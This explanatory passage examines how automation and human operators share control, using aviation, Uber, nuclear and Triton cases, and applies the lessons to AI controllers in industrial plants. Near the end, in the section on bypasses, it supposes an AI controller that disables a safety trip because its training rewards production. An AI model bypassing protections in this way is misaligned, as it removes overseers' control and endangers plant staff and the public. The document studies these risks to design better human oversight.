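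The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also criticized how Uber relied on her. The company had removed a second operator from its test cars. It filmed the remaining one but rarely checked the recordings. Uber also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its automation was active. The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's braking, and began to monitor operators' attention as they drove.

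### What improves a handover

An earlier warning is the most direct remedy. Reviews summarized by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers given more time took over later but better. One review judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. A few studies also found that drivers were about half a second faster when they could predict the request, for instance because it followed a schedule. But a system can give early warning only of limits it can foresee. Uber's system alerted its operators before reaching the end of a mapped route, which is easy to predict, but it could not give the same early warning about a pedestrian it had misclassified.

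A gradual transfer keeps the automation working while the person gets ready. The 10-second wait in Regulation 157 is a simple example. Merat and colleagues found that drivers steered more steadily after a predictable switch-off than after one triggered when they had been looking away. This supports preparing people before they take over, but the study didn't test shared control. Shared steering could also have the problem Jäger and colleagues raised, where blended commands cancel each other out. The takeover times in the meta-analysis don't show whether sharing helps, because they end at the driver's first action.

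Drills have clearer support, though their value depends on how people run them. Drivers were a full second faster at their second takeover, but by then they knew what a takeover was like and that another might come. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they had practised many times. The pilots handled these well when they came in the familiar way, but when they came unexpectedly, the responses were less appropriate and varied much more from one pilot to another. BEA also criticized simulator sessions that follow a known script, and recommended regular compulsory practice in recognizing and recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. Drills should therefore vary the fault and its timing, and sometimes come unannounced.

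Periods of manual operation can keep people attentive as well as skilled. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes an experiment in which people supervised an automated engine display while doing two other tasks in a flight simulation. For the first 40 minutes, they missed most of the automation's failures. Some of them then ran the engine task by hand for 10 minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed than they had before. The experiment lasted three half-hour sessions, so it doesn't show how often an operator who works with automation for years would need a period of manual operation.

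### Proving that people can run a facility without its AI

Many safety plans for industrial AI end with a promise that staff will switch to manual control. Some writers on AI safety want facilities to demonstrate that they can do this, for example by showing that they could operate for 72 hours without their AI, under stress and with their current staff.

For a chemical plant, such a demonstration would start with written triggers, such as corrupted sensor data or AI commands that make a process oscillate. The console operator would be allowed to switch the AI off without first asking the team that maintains it. The plant would also set a target time for reaching stable manual control, perhaps 30 minutes, and test itself against it in drills. Other useful measures include the error rate without the AI, the share of staff who have taken part in a drill, and how often operators overrule the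 AI in normal operation.

The drill has to remove everything staff would lose in a real failure. A plant may keep its gauges, alarms and paper procedures but lose the software that sorts hundreds of alarms by importance or suggests settings for each unit. A newer operator may never have run the plant without that software. Independent trips would still shut down the process if it became dangerous, but they wouldn't help staff keep it running safely.

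The case for these tests rests mostly on aviation and laboratory studies. There is little direct evidence on how quickly plant operators lose competence when an AI does the routine work, and 72 hours is a convenient figure, not one derived from data. The right test length depends on the facility. A plant that can shut down safely within minutes and stay shut needs people who can manage the shutdown, and running it by hand for three days would mainly protect its income. A hospital or water utility can't stop, so its staff may have to work without the AI for as long as repairs take.

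An announced drill on a quiet weekday with the best crew on shift would prove very little. The NRC's simulator tests for nuclear operators are a better model because every crew must finish in time. A facility that adopted that rule would have to test the night shift and the newest operator, and include at least some failures that nobody on duty expected.

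## Unclear modes and conflicting commands

Even a well-trained operator can make an emergency worse by misjudging what the automation is doing or by giving commands that oppose the automation's. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode is active. A command conflict occurs when two parties control the same actuator, or the same motion through different actuators. Each problem can occur alone, but mode confusion often keeps the operator from noticing a conflict until it is too late to resolve it.

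### Losing track of the mode

A mode is an operating state with its own goals and its own response to inputs. Suppose a dial on a tank's controller sets the heater's power in manual mode and the target temperature in automatic mode. An operator who wants half power turns the dial to 50. If the controller is in automatic mode, this sets the target to 50 °C, so if the tank is at 58 °C, the controller turns the heater off.

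*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding its behaviour and predicting the next one. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists several common design flaws that make this harder, including poor feedback, a mode that behaves like the others except in one respect, and mode changes that the user didn't command.

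An Airbus A310 changed modes without a command from its crew while approaching Paris Orly on 24 September 1994. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), which is mainly about an earlier crash, includes the preliminary French findings. The captain was flying by hand with the automatic thrust control on. When the crew extended the flaps, the aircraft was 2 knots too fast for the new setting, and the automation switched from its descent mode to one that takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the control panel. The crew had selected 4,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. They didn't notice the mode change, and the thrust levers moved forward. The pilot then pushed the control column to lower the nose while using a switch to adjust the tail the opposite way. The nose rose to 59°, and the aircraft climbed to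 4,000 feet and stalled. The crew recovered at 830 feet.

People can agree with automation because they have misread its mode. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) argues that disagreement must come before mode confusion, since a pilot who agrees with the autopilot isn't confused, but this seems too narrow. At Orly, the mode changed before the crew had noticed anything to disagree with. On Air France 447, the pilot probably followed guidance bars that had reappeared with a different target.

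### Four ways to settle a conflict

A system that accepts commands from two parties needs a rule for which command to follow when the two conflict. If the designer doesn't choose a rule, the wiring and software will still determine which command takes effect.

Under a *human wins* rule, a person's command cancels the automation's, as when a driver brakes and the cruise control switches off. This helps with hazards that no sensor measures, but it also lets a mistaken person cancel a correct protective action.

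Under *automation wins*, the person's command has no effect. The tank's 85 °C trip works this way, so the operator can't correct the result if the trip's sensor is wrong.

A *last command wins* rule favours whichever party issues commands more often. If the tank's controller sends a new power setting every second, an operator who switches the heater off will get at most one second without heat. An AI controller that updates its commands ten times a second would reduce that to a tenth of a second.

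When a system adds conflicting commands together, it carries out each one only partly. If a driver brakes while the automation opens the throttle, the car may hold a steady speed with the engine and brakes both working hard, then lurch when either stops. Jäger and colleagues warned that averaging opposite steering commands can cause a collision. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* points out that a blended system can avoid this only by overriding the operator or giving them complete control. The designer therefore still has to decide who has priority.

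### How the 737 MAX's automatic trim worked

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the aircraft's tail.

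Two surfaces on the tail tilt the nose up or down. Pilots move the smaller one, the elevator, by pushing or pulling the control column. The larger one, the horizontal stabilizer, sets the attitude the aircraft holds when nobody pushes or pulls. Adjusting the stabilizer is called trimming, and pilots normally do it with electric switches on the control wheel. If the stabilizer is too far out of position, the elevator may not be powerful enough to compensate.

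MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. It trimmed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was too high. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), gives the rate as 0.27° per second and the maximum movement as 2.5°, so a full movement took

2.5 / 0.27 = 9.3 seconds.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could start this movement. MCAS didn't compare the two readings.

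Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches, because the stabilizer followed the most recent command. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high, the software trimmed the nose down again 5 seconds later. It could repeat this for as long as the reading stayed high. Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position, so a pilot who reversed only 2° of each 2.5° movement would be 5° out of trim after ten rounds.

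Two cutout switches between the pilots could stop MCAS for good by disconnecting the trim motor. This also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer.

### Three crews with the same fault

MCAS activated because of a faulty left-hand sensor on three flights, two of them by the same aircraft.

| | Earlier Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
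|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading above right | About 20° | About 20° | 59.2° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Cutout switches | Off, on, then off for the rest of the flight | Not used | Off, then apparently on again |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 people killed | 157 people killed |

("Off" means that the switches had disconnected the trim motor.)

On all three flights, the captain's control column began shaking around take-off to warn of a stall. The captain's instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. MCAS activated only after the crew had retracted the flaps, when the pilots already had several warnings to deal with.

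The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, which identified the cause. He disconnected the motor again, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed. They also worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer.

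A different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air 610 on 29 October 2018. They countered two nose-down movements and then extended the flaps for almost 2 minutes, which took the aircraft out of the conditions in which MCAS operated. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again and trimmed the nose down more than 20 times over the next 6 minutes. The crew countered every movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

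The FAA then studied data from the earlier flight and concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could diagnose it and handle it with existing procedures. This inference was weak because it rested on only two crews, one of which had died. In an emergency directive on 7 November, the agency told pilots who encountered the fault to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

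The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 used the switches on 10 March 2019, after two automatic nose-down movements. The captain had only partly countered the first, so the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down when the trim motor stopped. The crew had to keep pulling back to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up movements by electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. MCAS trimmed the nose down again 5 seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

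This crew found the right switches, but using them removed the easiest way to undo what MCAS had already done. The cutout worked best if the crew restored the trim first. The FAA later required tests of how much force pilots needed to turn the trim wheel by hand, because of concerns that those forces had contributed to the accidents.

### What Boeing had tested

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly. To test this, engineers moved the stabilizer in a flight simulator as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate the sensor fault, so the pilots didn't also have to deal with a shaking column and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

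According to the NTSB, Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem and counter it with normal control movements, without needing exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the column, for example by trimming, and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

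The accident crews trimmed to relieve the force, as Boeing had assumed they would, but each time they released the switch, they reset MCAS. Boeing also expected pilots to recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts of no more than about 10 seconds and stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, so they may have thought they had solved the problem.

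Because Boeing assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly, it rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. That rating determined how strict the equipment's safety requirements were, so an untested assumption about pilots allowed a less reliable design that depended more heavily on them.

### The recommendations and the redesign

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to re-examine every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that might accompany the fault. Where pilots might respond differently, Boeing should change the design, procedures or training. The NTSB wanted other manufacturers of US-certified airliners to do the same, and foreign regulators to be told about the problem. It also called for validated ways to test assumptions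 about pilots, and regulations requiring their use. Finally, it recommended developing design standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action comes first, and making those tools compulsory. Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610 repeated all seven recommendations and added 25 more, according to *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* by the NTSB's chairman (Sumwalt, 2019).

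The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved its return in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares the readings from the two sensors and doesn't activate if they differ by more than 5.5°. Boeing based this limit on the sensors' tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. On the accident flights, the readings differed by 20° and 59°, far above the limit. MCAS can safely stay off when the readings differ too much, because the aircraft can fly normally without it.

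The new MCAS software also activates only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Pilots can still interrupt it with their trim switches, but doing so no longer resets it. When they release the switches, MCAS can complete only the rest of the original movement. Another limit stops MCAS before it leaves the elevator with too little power to control the aircraft. The two flight-control computers now also monitor each other and shut down erroneous trim commands.

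Boeing also enabled the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors on every 737 MAX. It had worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Pilots received new training and eight new or revised procedures. More fundamentally, the FAA required that safety after any foreseeable stabilizer failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

### China Airlines 140: commands that add together

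On 26 April 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around levers, which command the aircraft to abandon a landing and climb. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode. Instead, the crew engaged the autopilot, which also went into that mode.

The first officer pushed the column forward, which moved the elevator, to get back down to the approach path. The autopilot was commanding a climb, so it moved the stabilizer the other way. The NTSB (1994) found that the stabilizer moved for 18 seconds until it reached its limit, and that the autopilot stayed on for another 12. During this time, the two commands partly cancelled each other, and the aircraft descended almost as the first officer wanted.

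The stabilizer has about three times the area of the elevator. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the stabilizer stayed at its limit after the autopilot disengaged. The captain then took over without knowing its position. When he tried to abandon the landing, the extra thrust raised the nose further, to more than 50°. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

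A push of 15 kg on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in landing or go-around mode. The manual called this an "override", but pushing the column overrode only the autopilot's elevator commands and left the autopilot in control of the stabilizer. The crew also had little warning of what was happening. The pilots' trim switches had no effect while the autopilot was engaged, and the sound that normally accompanied electric trimming was absent.

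The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission describes three earlier cases of the same problem. In 1985, pilots pushed against an autopilot that they apparently thought was off. In 1989 and 1991, crews thought the autopilot was still on after it had disconnected. The 1991 aircraft, near Moscow, climbed and stalled repeatedly before the crew recovered, reaching a nose-up angle of 88° and slowing to 30 knots.

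Airbus had added the 15 kg disconnection to other modes in 1988. In June 1993, it issued a modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Nagoya crew were above that height when they were pushing against the autopilot, so the modification would have covered them. But Airbus classed the change as "recommended" and described its benefits in terms of operations and passenger comfort. China Airlines postponed it until later maintenance. French authorities made it compulsory four months after the crash.

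### Überlingen: two authorities and no agreed priority

On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew received conflicting orders from two sources. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns of nearby aircraft and, if necessary, instructs pilots to climb or descend. The Tupolev's TCAS instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend.

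The air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, which reports the German investigators' findings, states that the crew kept descending after TCAS told them to climb. An earlier account, AINonline's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), states that the TCAS order came before the controller's. In both accounts, the Tupolev crew followed the controller. The Boeing crew followed a TCAS order to descend, so both aircraft descended.

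The Boeing received an order to descend at 21:34:56, according to the accident archive BAAA, and the two aircraft collided at 21:35:32, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The crews therefore had 36 seconds to avoid the collision. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to the official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Albright (2012), in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, notes that US rules told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, but the international rules did not settle the matter. It would therefore be unfair to treat the Tupolev crew's actions simply as disobedience. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had missed each other by 35 feet after a similar conflict.

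A good reason to give TCAS priority over the controller is that its orders send the two aircraft in opposite directions, which works only if both crews obey. The Tupolev crew didn't tell the controller about their order to climb, so he couldn't take it into account. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS order takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, makes an exception for fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground.

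### Making authority clear

These accidents support giving only one party authority at a time, but that authority has to cover the whole motion. On the A300, the pilot and autopilot used separate surfaces, so no actuator received conflicting commands, yet both were controlling the aircraft's pitch. The NTSB found that Boeing and Douglas autopilots could disconnect in such a conflict in several ways, for example when the pilot used the trim switch or pushed hard on the column.

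The NTSB also objected that the Airbus modification still left the autopilot engaged below 400 feet. Airbus reasoned that pilots would need only small corrections so close to landing. But an aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute takes 34 seconds to reach the ground from that height, almost twice as long as the stabilizer took to reach its limit at Nagoya.

Both sides should know when authority changes. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends clearly announcing each mode change and always displaying the current mode, its goals and what would make it change. People can also acknowledge a transfer aloud. Less than half a minute before the order to descend, the DHL co-pilot handed control to the captain, who confirmed the transfer a second later. At Nagoya, the captain also took over from his first officer, but neither knew about the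 stabilizer. An acknowledgement should therefore cover the system's condition as well as who is controlling it.

Once a person has disengaged the automation, it should stay disengaged until someone deliberately turns it back on. Pilots could interrupt the original MCAS with the trim switch, but it could activate again every time they released the switch. The cutout switches kept MCAS off but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. A better cutout would disconnect only the source of the bad commands, so that the operator could still use the actuator, provided it hadn't failed.

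Designers and regulators should also decide in advance whose commands take priority, because a crew with 36 seconds can't settle it during the emergency. Many people would instinctively choose the human's.

### Three Mile Island and the limits of human priority

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. Two large pumps started automatically and began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, which was the correct response.

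The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that helps control the reactor's pressure. The level was rising even though the reactor was losing water. They had learned to keep the level within limits and feared that the system would fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

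The operators at Three Mile Island overrode the automation without resistance, as the design allowed, but they had misunderstood the condition of the plant. Better staff alone might not have prevented this. BTW Media's *three mile island control room instrumentation accountability* notes that these operators had done better than the national average in their licensing. It also describes a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and operators interrupted the injection before they had isolated the leak. The core was not damaged in the Davis-Besse event.

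The British nuclear regulator's rule against switching off a safety system that is responding correctly would have protected the core. A similar lock on the 737 MAX could have been disastrous, because the faulty sensor showed a continuing demand for nose-down trim and the software could not detect that the demand was false.

Which side should win depends on how likely the protection is to be right and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the protection is right when a person disagrees with it. Let M be the harm if the person wrongly stops it, and F the harm if it wrongly continues. Giving the protection priority causes less expected harm when

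p × M > (1 − p) × F.

Suppose that wrongly stopping a reactor's emergency cooling is 100 times as harmful as wrongly continuing it. The cooling should have priority if it has more than about a 1% chance of being right. For MCAS, wrongly continuing was the worse error. It could crash the aircraft, while stopping MCAS unnecessarily would have left the pilot with a lighter control column in some rare manoeuvres. If wrongly continuing is 100 times as harmful, MCAS should have priority only if it is more than about 99% likely to be right, and no designer could justify that confidence with a single unchecked sensor. The ratios are illustrative, but because the worse error differs between the two systems, one priority rule can't suit both.

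A middle course is to let people stop a protective action only when independent measurements show that it is no longer needed. At Three Mile Island, a rule requiring both an adequate water level and a stable pressure would have kept the pumps running, because the pressure was falling while the level rose. The measurements have to include some that didn't trigger the action. On the 737 MAX, rechecking the faulty sensor would only have repeated the error, but comparing it with the sensor on the other side would have exposed it.

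## Shared faults, bypasses and the limits of risk reduction

Giving a protection system priority over the operator helps only if the system works when it is needed. A fault in the ordinary controller usually becomes obvious quickly, because the temperature drifts or the product comes out wrong, but a fault in the override may have no visible effect for months, because the override does not act until someone needs it.

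Engineers therefore test overrides on a schedule and estimate the chance that one has failed since its last test. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and the tests are a time T apart, that chance rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. Goteti takes the average as the probability of failure on demand:

λT / 2.

An override that fails dangerously once per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) has an average probability of failure of 0.0044. Monthly tests would reduce that to one twelfth.

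This estimate assumes that any fault will show up in a test or when the override is needed, and that nobody has disabled the override. At the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, faults went unnoticed and two redundant channels failed together.

### Salem, February 1983

Salem Unit 1 is a pressurized-water reactor in New Jersey. Its control rods stayed out of the core only while electricity flowed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either breaker would drop the rods and stop the chain reaction. When the protection system detected a hazard, it signalled both breakers to open.

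On 22 February the reactor was starting up, at 20% power, when part of the plant lost electricity. The operators lost control of the water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The water level fell until the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened.

A supervisor had noticed the trouble and ordered a manual trip at about the same moment. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the trip switch and had to put it back. Even so, the reactor shut down 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal, according to the NRC's (1983) answers to Senator Joseph Biden. The operators had many other alarms to deal with and didn't notice that the automatic trip had failed.

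The plant computer had recorded the failure. Its printout listed the time of each event, but the staff who reviewed it checked only the order, not the intervals between events. They concluded that the reactor had tripped automatically, and a manager approved a restart the next day. The NRC later found that the restart had not been justified.

On 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, low water in a steam generator produced another trip signal. Again neither breaker opened. The operators assessed the state of the plant and then tripped the reactor by hand. *Licensee Event Report* (Frahm, 1983), the plant's own account, gives the delay as 25 seconds, while the NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* gives about 30.

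The operators could have acted sooner if they had trusted the alarm that announced the trip signal. The NRC staff found that they neither understood nor trusted it (Dircks, 1983, *Salem Restart Status Report*). They had some reason to doubt it, because later tests showed that a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could set off the alarm without fully activating the protection system. The operators took about 30 minutes to realize that the automatic trip had failed. The failure three days earlier came to light on 26 February, after NRC inspectors asked questions and the plant's staff went back to the printout.

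Both events were mild because the reactor was at low power. According to the NRC's analysis, if the reactor had lost all its feedwater at full power, a manual trip within 30 seconds would still have prevented appreciable heating, but a trip after about 90 seconds would have done little to limit the peak pressure. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis, put the chance of core damage at 0.0023 for each event.

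Before Salem, the NRC's staff had assumed that a reactor's trip system would fail on about three demands in 100,000. Two independent failures in a row would then have a probability of about one in a billion. But once the breakers had stuck, those odds no longer applied to the next demand, because a failed override stays failed until somebody finds the fault. At Salem, the operators' quick response on 22 February had hidden it.

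### Why the manual trip worked

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment released a latch when its coil lost power, and the shunt attachment opened the breaker when its coil received power. The manual switch acted on both attachments, but the automatic signal acted only on the undervoltage attachment, whose latch had jammed.

The undervoltage attachment would trip the reactor if the power was cut or a wire broke, so relying on it had seemed safer, but cutting the power couldn't free a jammed latch. The shunt attachment didn't depend on the latch, but it needed electricity and so couldn't work in a power cut. It shut the reactor down twice in four days, although, according to Dircks, the rules did not require it to be safety grade and the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it.

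The latches probably jammed from a combination of dirt, wear, poor lubrication and corrosion. Plant staff had done no preventive maintenance on either breaker since installation. In January 1983, after a breaker stuck at Salem's other reactor, technicians cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage attachments on all of Unit 1's trip breakers, including the two that later failed, but they didn't follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. The quality assurance department didn't review the work because it was classified as unrelated to safety.

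Testing hadn't revealed the problem either. Staff tested each breaker's undervoltage attachment only once every two months. They also opened the breakers every week, but with the shunt attachment, so these tests couldn't detect a jammed undervoltage latch. The weekly tests may have contributed to the failure, since Dircks lists vibration from repeated operation among the possible causes of latch damage.

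The fault was also intermittent. Both breakers had opened correctly on 20 February, two days before they failed. A consultant to the NRC therefore objected to a proposed test that an attachment could pass despite a failure, if it then worked often enough. The consultant considered even one failure a sign of severe problems in the mechanism.

In July 1983, the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* set out changes for the whole US nuclear industry. (An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip.) In pressurized-water reactors with trip breakers like Salem's, the automatic signal now had to operate the shunt attachment too. The NRC's *Issue 75* records that plants also had to test the two attachments independently. A test that triggers both together will succeed even if one is stuck.

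Before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, plants also had to establish why it had happened and whether the safety equipment had worked. Salem agreed to have a supervisor who knew how quickly each piece of equipment should respond review the computer printout. The NRC proposed a penalty of $850,000, the largest fine to that time according to *Fission Stories #106* (Lochbaum, 2012).

Adding a second automatic route dealt with the jammed latch, but not the management failures behind it. The misclassified work order and missing maintenance could have affected other equipment in the plant. At a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), J. Ebersole suggested that the staff look for shared failures in all reactor safety systems, not just the trip system. This broader lesson applies to any facility where the same people maintain every layer of protection.

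### How shared faults limit redundancy

With one-out-of-two voting, two independent channels that each fail on one demand in 100 both fail with a probability of 0.0001. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables both. Engineers call this fraction β (beta). The shared failures have a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The rest remain independent, so the total is

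0.0005 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059.

A small proportion of shared faults has made the pair of channels about six times as likely to fail. Adding a third channel barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too.

| Channels, any of which can trip the plant | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| Three | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |

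Reducing β is more useful than adding a third channel. If better separation halved β to 2.5%, the probability of two channels failing together would fall to about 0.00035.

Real equipment can share more than 5% of its failures. The NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* analyses the January 1983 failure at Salem's other reactor, when one breaker stuck and the other worked. In its model, a breaker has a 0.0015 chance of failing, which rises to 0.19 if the other has already failed. The chance of both failing is therefore about 0.00028, more than 120 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

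The jump from 0.0015 to 0.19 also shows how much one failure can indicate about the remaining channel. Although the reactor had shut down safely in January, the event was better evidence that the surviving breaker might soon stick too than that redundancy worked.

The calculation's accuracy depends on the estimate of β, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. Goteti also warns that ordinary calculations of failure on demand cover only random hardware failures. Software bugs and wrong specifications cause systematic failures, which recur every time the same conditions do, and Goteti knows of no mathematical model for them.

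### What the NRC expects of manual controls

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (May 2024) tells the agency's reviewers how to assess shared design faults in digital control systems. It states that most such systems are too complex to test fully. Redundant channels may fail together if they have the same requirements, run copies of the same software, or share networks, power supplies or maintenance tools. They may also fail together because of interactions that nobody has identified.

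A plant can deal with a shared fault by providing a different means of protection, which may be automatic or manual. The guidance accepts a manual action if it meets these conditions:

- It must be feasible. Operators must be able to carry it out in the time available, with controls they can reach under the conditions of the accident.
- It must be reliable, and the applicant has to demonstrate this through a human factors evaluation.
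- The controls and displays must be diverse, meaning that the fault in the digital system is unlikely to disable them too.
- The manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the fault could affect, so that the command doesn't have to pass through it.

The manual equipment doesn't always have to be safety grade, as long as it is good enough for the job. Applicants can also propose other ways of meeting the regulations.

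Salem's manual switch illustrates the last two conditions. Its signal didn't pass through the automatic logic, and it operated a different attachment, but it still relied on the same breakers. If the breakers had jammed, the operators would have needed to cut the power to the rods elsewhere. In 1983 the procedure was to send someone to a room two floors below, which the NRC estimated would take about a minute. Revised procedures later added a way to cut the power from the control room.

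An AI and its backup can share faults. Suppose an AI runs a chemical reactor, with a simple, verified controller ready to take over. Both read the same thermometer, run on the same operating system and send commands through the same network. The operator's stop button is an icon on a screen connected to that network.

| What the AI and backup share | How one fault defeats both | A more independent arrangement |
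|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | It reads 20 °C low, so neither controller detects the overheating | A different type of sensor with its own display |
| Operating system | A faulty update freezes both computers | A relay or a controller on a different platform |
| Network | A failed switch blocks the AI, the backup and the stop icon | A button wired directly to the valve's power supply |

Pressing the wired button would cut the power, and a spring would close the feed valve, whatever commands were still arriving over the network. The operator would also need the separate temperature display, because someone whose screen shows a normal temperature has little reason to press the button. The plant would then have to show that its crews could recognize the problem and press the button in time.

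Using a second AI as the backup doesn't guarantee diversity, even if another company built it. If both models learned from records with no example of a particular failure, both may mishandle it. The NRC's concern about identical requirements also applies, since two teams working from the same mistaken specification can build the same mistake into different programs.

Testing can't rule out shared faults in a complex AI either. The NRC lets applicants dismiss a shared design fault by testing alone only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. Ten sensors with 4,096 possible readings each give more than 10³⁶ combinations, before counting sequences, and testing a billion of them a second would take more than 10¹⁹ years. A simple relay circuit with a few on-off inputs can be tested this thoroughly, which is a strong reason to keep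 the override simple even if the controller is complex.

The guidance also covers partial failures. An emergency cooling system might start in only one of its divisions while the display shows that it has started fully. Operators may take longer to discover and correct this than if nothing had started. The display for an AI's stop control should therefore show what the valve or motor has done, not just that the computer has sent a command.

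### Bypasses

A bypass leaves the same gap in protection as a hidden fault, and its contribution to risk is simple to calculate. For the override with an average probability of failure of 0.0044, a bypass lasting 38 hours a year would double the figure:

38 / 8,760 = 0.0043.

Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. Operators often need bypasses during start-up, when pressures and temperatures are changing and faults left over from maintenance can first cause trouble. A forgotten bypass is worse, because the probability of failure stays at 1 until someone notices.

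Good practice is to limit each bypass to one channel and a fixed time, display it prominently and provide other protection while it lasts. At Salem, bypass breakers could replace a main trip breaker during testing. After the 1983 failures, NRC staff required regular tests of the bypass breakers as well, because a jammed bypass breaker would offer no protection.

Some bypasses are permanent design decisions, such as Uber's disabling of Volvo's emergency braking. The reason may be sensible, for example to prevent two systems from issuing conflicting commands, but the safety case must then hold without the disabled layer.

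An AI controller shouldn't have permission to create a bypass. If its training rewards production and a trip stops production, disabling the trip increases the reward. The AI could do this without hostile intent if it can access the setting and its objective leaves out the value of protection. Requiring a person to turn a physical key is a simple way to prevent the AI from changing the setting.

### The Triton attack

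In 2017, attackers showed that someone with access to a plant's network could tamper with the safety system itself. They broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and installed malicious software, which security researchers named Triton, on the controllers. A key switch on the controllers could have prevented reprogramming, but staff had left it in a position that allowed changes. The attack was discovered when some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant.

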